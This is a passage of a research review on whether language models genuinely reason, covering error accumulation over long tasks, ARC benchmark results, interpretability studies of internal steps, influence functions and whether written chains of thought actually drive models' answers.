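| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve most five-disk puzzles but almost none with nine disks, even though it chooses moves the same way in both.

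Shojaee and colleagues tested whether such errors come from random sampling. Language models normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so a long list gives them many chances to draw a bad one. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it still failed, and at Tower of Hanoi it failed slightly sooner. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause. But a model's most probable token can also be wrong, and those errors add up in the same way.

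A constant error rate doesn't explain the shorter chains of thought, and it would have to be far higher in River Crossing than in Tower of Hanoi.

### Carrying out a plan

Solving a multistep problem requires deciding on the steps and then carrying them out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested only the second part by giving models the plan and the facts they needed. They provided a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named words whose numbers the model had to look up and add to a running total.

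All but the smallest models tested made almost no mistakes on the first word. When they had to give each new total without writing any reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 words. Larger models stayed correct for more words, although the task needed no more knowledge than the smaller ones had.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. Even when all of these were correct, models did somewhat worse after 100 turns than at the start, so length was part of the cause. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on the next word. Length had little effect on very large models, but they still made more errors when the earlier answers contained errors.

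This effect fits the idea that models continue patterns, since another wrong total is a likely continuation after a run of wrong totals. A system that only applied the rule would carry its last error forward but make no new ones. Sinha and colleagues counted a step as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, so errors carried forward don't explain the result. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or they may have ignored the bad history, since their chains of thought did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models without extended reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

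The researchers then asked each model to total many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models couldn't manage more than six words. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one in every 10,000 steps and Claude about one in every 2,000. This difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step makes the list five times as long. At GPT-5's error rate, a model would solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 90% of the time.

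Adding numbers is an easier case than most because a model can add them in any order or in groups. In Tower of Hanoi, however, each move depends on the position left by the previous moves.

### Is there a fixed limit?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that exact work of this kind has a limit that training can't remove. In their main test, a model had to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbouring items. Each of the twelve models tested fell below 50% accuracy at some point between 19 and 31 required swaps. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed thirty, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than fifty. On puzzles that needed more than twenty swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% on their own and 76% to 94% with a search program.

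Guo and colleagues fit the results with an error rate that rises during the solution. For GPT-4o it is

error at step d = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

or 3% at the tenth step and 5% at the thirtieth. They suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, which makes it harder for the model to find the current state. But they measured this spread in several open models, and by their own estimate it accounts for only about a ninth of the increase. They leave the link between their theorem about attention and the error rate as an open problem.

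Guo and colleagues' main evidence that training can't raise the limit is that training on 5,000 worked solutions improved one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by only 0.9 percentage points. This result from one model is too little evidence to establish a limit for others. In the five-object puzzle, small transformers trained to write down the order after every move made no errors in up to 128 moves. Five objects are easier to track than sixteen, but the result still counts against a general limit of about thirty exact steps. o3-mini also did slightly better than the larger o3, at 31 swaps compared with 29. Guo and colleagues attribute this to how o3-mini searches. Training can change how a model searches, so this result also counts against such a limit.

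The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.5, and the best current models are several generations ahead of those in Apple's study. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said models from GPT-5.5 on do not have it. The Quanta essay gives no test scores to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati, who thinks models mostly retrieve instead of reasoning, agrees that newer ones can follow more steps, but doubts that they have usually learned the underlying algorithm.

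Longer solutions alone won't settle that disagreement, because a model could improve either by drawing on more examples or by applying an algorithm with fewer mistakes. Changing the puzzle's rules slightly should help distinguish the two. A model that had learned the algorithm could adapt it and continue for about as long as before, while one that relied on examples would make mistakes early.

### Coloured grids

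François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test solvers on unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule, from a simpler set called ConceptARC, is to remove the top and bottom objects. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and inside versus outside, and each has its own rule. Chollet designed them so that solving them requires building new programs, which he thinks language models can't do.

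Models have since caught up. In the 2025 competition on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 95.0% for the model of that name, but the model was not tested on the same private tasks or under the competition's rules.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested whether models that solve abstract grid puzzles use the intended rules. They gave three models 480 ConceptARC tasks and had each model state its rule as well as produce the grid. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something the designers hadn't intended, versus about 7% for people.

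Many of the unintended rules relied on the format of the grids, which people saw in colour and the models read as digits standing for colours. In the task about the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked for the examples but failed on the new grid. In another task, which was to pick the colour in the middle, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the second-smallest of the least common digits, which happened to give the right answer.

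An unintended rule is still a rule, and finding it may take several steps. The study shows that a correct grid can come from a rule that won't extend as far as the designers assume. The comparison with people is uneven, because about 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody has tested whether people would use number tricks if they saw digits. A model's stated rule might also differ from the one it used, although the grid and the stated rule agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

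Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which doesn't change the tasks. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from 23% to 15% on the second, so part of its skill depended on the notation. The model may have used tricks with numbers, or it may have been trained on so many grids of digits that it reads them more accurately.

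When the models received pictures instead of text, they made the opposite error. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, so it often identified the rule but failed to produce the grid.

### One rule, many uses

Most ARC tasks have only one to three test grids, which is too few to show how reliably a model applies a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks with ten test grids each. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

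If the model were equally likely to solve every grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1% of tasks. So it seems to have a reliable rule for some tasks and a partial one for many others. Part of the difficulty is that three examples leave room for wrong guesses. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small network on these tasks alone. It solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks with three examples of each task, and in 58% with 24 examples. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, needing so many examples is still a weakness, because the researchers had checked that three were enough to identify each rule.

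*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models can use a rule in other ways besides producing the usual grid. A model also had to write a program for the rule, say which of five new input-output pairs followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84% to 89% of the ordinary grids right. Those three and two weaker models passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks. On 50 new, previously unpublished tasks, the figure was 1% to 8%.

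Requiring models to pass all five tests explains some of the drop. A model that passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five 44% of the time if the results were independent. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning effort. The human check on the new tasks was light because the researchers kept a task if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it.

Beger and colleagues also found that models often contradicted a rule they had stated correctly. This bears on the normative sense, because someone who accepts a rule ought to judge cases by it. But each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its stated rule when it judged the pairs. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent when the same tests were repeated. It passed all five tests on 185 of 400 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but it passed only 146 tasks both times. The contradictions may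 therefore show that models don't always find the same rule each time, rather than that they accept a rule and then ignore it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. A player must work out what the controls do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

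At first, models could do almost nothing. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September 2026, OpenAI could list these scores on the three versions of the test:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
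|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

The increase from 7.8% to 99.9% depends partly on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9%, but only for a harness that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write for itself, Astra's best score was 62.7%. OpenAI's note about the harness concerns Astra, so Sol may have played under different conditions.

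The harness matters a great deal. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the other. Critics attribute the result to the harness, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But the second harness lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as the human players could, and doesn't solve any part of a game. And 62.7% is still far above the earlier scores, which presumably came from the standard harness, since ARC Prize only announced with Astra's results that it would report both.

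Astra's play is also hard to explain as retrieval of stored solutions. In the standard harness it wrote compact notes on each game, including one that recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying. It invented abbreviations for the mechanisms it found and listed planned moves in order. With the second harness, at the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even models able to finish the games would need many more actions than people.

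ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change", though not AGI. Such a jump in score does not require an equally large jump in ability. The games call for exploring, building a model of the game, setting a goal and carrying out a plan. If a player needs all four and does each successfully half the time, it will succeed at the whole task about 6% of the time, compared with 96% if it does each successfully 99% of the time. But ARC Prize also noticed that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people, with little in between. That looks more like finding the right idea than gradually becoming more skilled.

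Astra may have practised on many similar games, but that practice would have to teach it how to investigate a game whose rules it doesn't know. That skill is much closer to ad hoc reasoning than a stock of answers is. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal. A player that misunderstands one soon finds out, because its actions don't have the effects it predicted.

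## What is seen inside the models

GPT-6 Astra's moves and notes in the ARC games don't show how the network produced them. Researchers study that process by observing and changing the activity inside a network. On questions much like the one about Tesla and radon, they have found the unstated middle step and replaced it with another. These results are the most direct evidence available on the question in its mechanism sense.

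### Finding a feature and changing it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Their method, circuit tracing, has four steps:

1. *Replace the neurons.* A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore trained a substitute that imitates the neurons' output with 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time.
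2. *Label the features.* They look at passages of text in which a feature is active. If the passages are all about Texas, they label it "Texas".
3. *Trace the effects.* For one prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of later features and the score of the answer. They drop the weak effects and group related features by hand. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features led to which.
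4. *Intervene.* They suppress or add a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The first three steps describe the substitute, which reproduces Claude's activity only approximately. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, and the fourth step tests it.

### Texas on the way to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model likely to name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

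They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas run with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

Finding the Texas features alone would have been much weaker evidence. Dallas and Texas occur together so often that a model might represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", whether or not it uses Texas to find the capital. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. Changing Texas to California, however, made the model answer Sacramento. Almost any damage to a network can cause a mistake, but only a model that looks up the capital of whatever state it has represented should make this particular one.

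The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside the path through Texas, as one would expect if the model had also learned that the two names often occur together. A single answer can therefore draw on both association and multistep inference, which counts against a sharp division between them. The experiment doesn't measure how much each path contributes when the model runs normally, because the researchers can make an inserted feature as strong as they like. They had to make some replacements stronger than others, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

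### Spiders, ants and France

One successful swap could be a lucky choice of example. *A global workspace in language models* summarises a longer paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tested the same idea on more questions and newer models. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. The researchers calculate how a small change in activity at one layer affects the final layer at the same position and later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

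J(layer) = average of ∂(activity at the final layer) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Researchers can use this matrix to translate the activity at a middle layer into a list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

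Over 50 two-hop questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pattern for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of the pattern for "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model identifies the spider first and its number of legs later. Where swaps failed, the model may have used a direct link from question to answer, or the lens may have missed part of how the model represents the middle step.

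Longer chains can also fit into one forward pass. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 without writing anything first. The lens showed 21 reaching the top of the list about 70% of the way through the network, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. Experiments that changed the activity at those depths confirmed the order.

A model can use the same middle step to answer different questions. Replacing France with China at that step, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. If the model had stored a separate link from France to each answer, one swap should not have changed them all. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

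### What the network does without these patterns

The patterns that the lens finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activity. To see what depends on them, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each position in the text, over a range of layers. In the heaviest version of this test, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

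A model can also use the same piece of information through two routes. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model can also break lines at the right length while the lens shows no numbers. When someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear, and swapping them changes the answer.

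This is probably the best evidence that one network contains two kinds of process, as a difference in kind would predict. But the boundary isn't where most people would put it, because removing the patterns also made the model worse at translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions, which often require only a single fact. The researchers call the tasks that survive "automatic", but they also suggest that surviving the removal could define the term, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need the patterns. The empirical finding is that practised skills such as continuing a text mostly survive, while combining facts does not.

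### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test of how far pattern matching can go, because it is clear what an exact method would be. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95. Claude does not seem to carry a 1, although the explanation it produced when the researchers asked included that step.

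The combination works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so only 95 fits well. Any estimate less than 5 off would identify the right answer, so the method would be exact if the estimates were always that good.

Claude also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. One example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, so the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Memorising "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain why the model uses the same feature for a citation.

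### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found less orderly arithmetic in four other models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They studied individual neurons instead of features. To find the important ones, they ran a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one neuron's activity with its activity on another problem, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the smaller Llama's performance.

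Many of these neurons respond to a simple property of the problem. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when the first number is even or when both numbers fall in certain ranges. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little support for 158, and the total is higher than for any other number, although no single neuron identifies 158 as the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and classify it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

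When researchers switched off all the neurons for one property, accuracy on problems with that property fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems usually fell less. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, so a lack of neurons doesn't explain its mistakes. But on the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

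Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, the heuristics already accounted for most of the accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method or that an exact method was gradually taking over.

The way these models read numbers may have encouraged this approach. Llama 3 reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, not as separate digits. The schoolbook method requires separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to it.

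### When do small patterns make an algorithm?

"Algorithm" usually means a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every problem of a certain type. Llama's heuristics don't meet that definition, since the model gets some sums wrong even within its range. They aren't a table of answers either. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, but only 3,200 neurons account for most of the model's ability to add, and each helps with many sums.

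Column addition and long multiplication both rely on memorised tables for single digits, so the heuristics' small size can't be what disqualifies them as multistep reasoning. Column addition works for numbers of any length because each column passes a result to the next. The heuristics mostly work in parallel, and their contributions are added together. Longer numbers would require new heuristics for the new ranges, while column addition would only need more steps.

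Claude's two paths fall between these cases. Each contains a short series of steps, and together they come close to an exact method. But the estimate has to stay within 5 of the answer, so its percentage error must shrink as the numbers get longer, from at most about 5% when the sum is near 100 to about 0.05% when it is near 10,000.

When calculating "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 found 21, then 42, then 49. It may well have used something like a bag of heuristics for each operation, but the calculation as a whole was multistep inference because each result went into the next operation. So a process can be pattern matching at one scale and reasoning at a larger one. This supports both the argument that each step of reasoning is a recognition and the objection that how the steps combine makes a difference.

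### Which documents an answer depends on

Another way to study how a model reaches an answer is to ask what it learned the answer from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ideally, they would have removed one document at a time from the training data, retrained the model and checked how the answer changed. That would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect with an *influence function*:

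influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on the document, and f is the log-probability of its answer. −∇L(x) is the direction in which learning from the document pushes the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much each change would raise the loss on the rest of the training data, and ∇f measures how much the resulting change would raise the answer's log-probability. In a separate test, removing the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining the model reduced accuracy more than removing random documents did.

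Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematics problems, which it solved in writing. The problems involved two-step arithmetic, linear equations or the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence. They then searched the top of each ranking for the answer or, in the slope problems, for a method:

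| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics problems with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope problems with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 80% | 100% |

(The paper mentions only two mathematics problems with an answer in the top 500, which would be 5% of 40.)

One training document that influenced the models' answers to slope problems was JavaScript code that divides the difference between two y values by the difference between two x values. Documents that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned by applying procedures learned from many documents, not by retrieving answers.

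They also consider the opposite explanation, that the sample missed the documents with the answers. Its 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data. But they found steps from 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents outside the top 500, so the models had seen these steps, but the documents containing them had little influence. This is a good reply for arithmetic. It is weaker for slopes and equations, where they found only three such steps, and slopes provide the clearest evidence that procedures matter.

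The method also measures influence on the whole written solution, including phrases that would be the same whatever numbers the problem used. A document could therefore score highly because it helps the model write in the style of a worked solution. Ruis and colleagues saw some effect of formatting, but similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents in the same way.

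Later work has made it less clear what influence functions detect. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), Kowal and colleagues found that the usual version tends to pick out documents about the general concepts in a question instead of the specific trait under study. If so, documents about slopes might rank highly because of their topic, whether or not they teach the method. In a 2025 comparison by Chang and colleagues, another method of this kind did worse on facts than an ordinary keyword search. The contrast between facts and mathematics in the Cohere models still needs an explanation, but it is weaker evidence of learned procedures than it first seemed.

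### From single answers to long reasoning

Most of this evidence concerns answers that take one forward pass. Pan and colleagues describe research on chains of thought that found some of the parts of the model that carry results from one written step to the next. In 2024, Cabannes and colleagues identified attention heads that attend to the previous written step and carry its result forward. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found neurons that correspond to particular states of a problem and update with each step, even when some written steps are wrong or missing.

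A model can run other processes while it writes out its steps. Dutta and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model worked towards an answer directly from the question while also following its chain of thought, and that the two routes came together in later layers. A similar mixture appeared within a single pass on the Dallas question.

Researchers have only begun to trace reasoning models this way. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) introduces attribution graphs that contain only the differences between a reasoning model and the model it was trained from. These graphs could help settle whether reinforcement learning adds new steps or makes existing ones more frequent, but they leave out whatever the original model already did, which could be most of the reasoning.

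Even for simple prompts, the explanations are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their method takes as given which earlier words the network attends to, so it can't explain why. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small", an important step worked by changing what the network attended to, and the graph didn't show it. The substitute may also reach the right output by steps that Claude doesn't take, a problem that Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* has since explored in a toy model. The Jacobian lens, in its basic form, finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens's results in the later layers converge on the model's output.

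Some of the work of interpreting attribution graphs is becoming easier. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group features, which people otherwise do by hand, though it tests this on only one model and 15 reference graphs. But an attribution graph explains one token, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. A full account of its reasoning would have to explain how the model chose its approach as well as how it produced each token.

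## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Reasoning models write their steps down, but the text may not show how they reach their answers. For the question about Tesla and radon, a model might write "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon" before it answers. We can ask whether writing that sentence makes the right answer more likely, whether the answer depends on the sentence's content (so that changing 86 to 79 would change "radon" to "gold"), and whether the sentence describes what the network did.

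These questions can have different answers. A model could settle on radon by association and then write a correct derivation that did not affect its choice. It could also write nonsense and still benefit, if the extra tokens let the network do more computation. Researchers therefore change the text or cut it short and check whether the answer changes. The results bear on the mechanism sense of the question and, when a model gives grounds for its answer, on the normative sense.

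### Search records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a maze, a record of a search through it and the correct path. The records came from A\*, a standard search method. At each step, A\* explores the square with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal. Because A\* follows fixed rules, a program can check every line of a record, which is hardly possible with reasoning written in ordinary prose.

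One network trained on the correct records. Another trained on records swapped between mazes, so that the search had nothing to do with the maze in question, and a third trained on the paths alone:

| Training text | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct record, then path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
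| Swapped record, then path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The network with swapped records never wrote a valid record, yet it found about as many paths as the network with correct records. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on the familiar mazes to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the network with correct records. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when only some of the records were swapped and recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the records can be incorrect as long as they are consistent.

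So writing helped greatly, and its apparent meaning didn't matter. But the same paper reports a different result for an existing language model, Qwen3-8B. On the mazes with long corridors, it got 78.2% right after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct records and 76.6% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the model trained with swapped records improved greatly, since it got only 1.3% before this training. But training on paths alone produced about the same gain, so the swapped records added nothing, while the correct ones removed nearly all the remaining errors.

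### When problems get longer

Kambhampati, who worked on the maze study, also took part in an experiment that limits its conclusion. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small networks on artificial school mathematics problems. In one, a model has to work out how many manatees a salt marsh has and how many organs each manatee has, then multiply. A program can check whether each written step uses the right quantities. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the researchers again swapped some networks' worked solutions between problems. For other networks, they scrambled part of the text:

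| Operations needed | Correct solutions | About 10% scrambled | About 30% scrambled | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 74.9% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 83.9% | 43.5% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 60.1% | 27.8% | 17.4% |

The network with swapped solutions solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. By fifteen operations, it was close to the roughly 15% that a program would get by always answering zero. Irrelevant text was therefore enough only for short problems. With the light scrambling, the checker rejected every solution the network wrote, but the scrambling did no harm, probably because most of the useful information was still there.

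Even for the network trained only on correct solutions, 31.6% of correct answers on the hardest problems followed an invalid derivation. More than half of these derivations had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in a step. Luck explains part of this. If nearly all the wrong answers also followed invalid derivations, then about 30% of invalid derivations ended in a right answer, twice the rate that always answering zero would achieve. Puduppully and colleagues add that an invalid derivation doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

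Reinforcement learning makes this question harder to answer because it changes what a model writes. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions to school mathematics problems, varying the share of solutions into which they inserted realistic errors. As that share rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60%, regardless of the share. When the model started from only eight three-line examples, such as one stating that 655 + 115 = 26, it reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% without any examples.

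Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of a solution from imitation and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. If so, the finished model may well write correct steps, so its success doesn't show that their content is unimportant. In the maze study, however, one network's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 63.7% during reinforcement learning, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid record fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

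### Dots in place of steps

Producing text before answering can help a model even when the text has no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a four-layer network lists of numbers and asked whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in each digit position. In the list 15, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The main experiment used three-digit numbers. With lists of twelve numbers, the network was right 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which is close to chance for this task, and 100% of the time when it first produced a long row of dots.

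Like Greenblatt's filler tokens, the dots give the network more positions to work with. At one dot it can add the first and second numbers, at another the first and third, and so on through all 66 pairs. The next layer can then check whether a third number completes any pair. To test whether the network used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze everything except its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The network still got 98% of answers right with 60% of the dots, and did worse with fewer.

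This works only for problems whose parts the network can solve in parallel, because dots, unlike written numbers, carry no result back to the first layer. If the usual conjecture holds, no reasonable number of dots would let a network track five objects through an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

The skill was also hard to learn. A network trained on dots alone got about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than one that answered immediately. To learn to use the dots, a network also needed training examples that included the sums for all the pairs, in the same fixed arrangement that the dots would later replace. Examples in which each step depended on the result of the one before, as in most human reasoning, didn't help. In 2024, commercial models did no better with such filler on ordinary benchmarks, though some recent ones answer more multi-hop questions correctly with it.

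### Altering one step at a time

These networks trained on unusual text, so they show what written steps can do without meaning, and leave open what happens in an ordinary reasoning model. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested finished models by slightly changing the numbers in one step of a chain of thought. They then made the model answer at once and measured how much less or more likely it had become to give its original final answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step was enough by itself. The score is the average size of the two effects:

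score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.90 to 0.88 in the intact chain, and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the altered one. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In some of them, the model appeared to check its own work.

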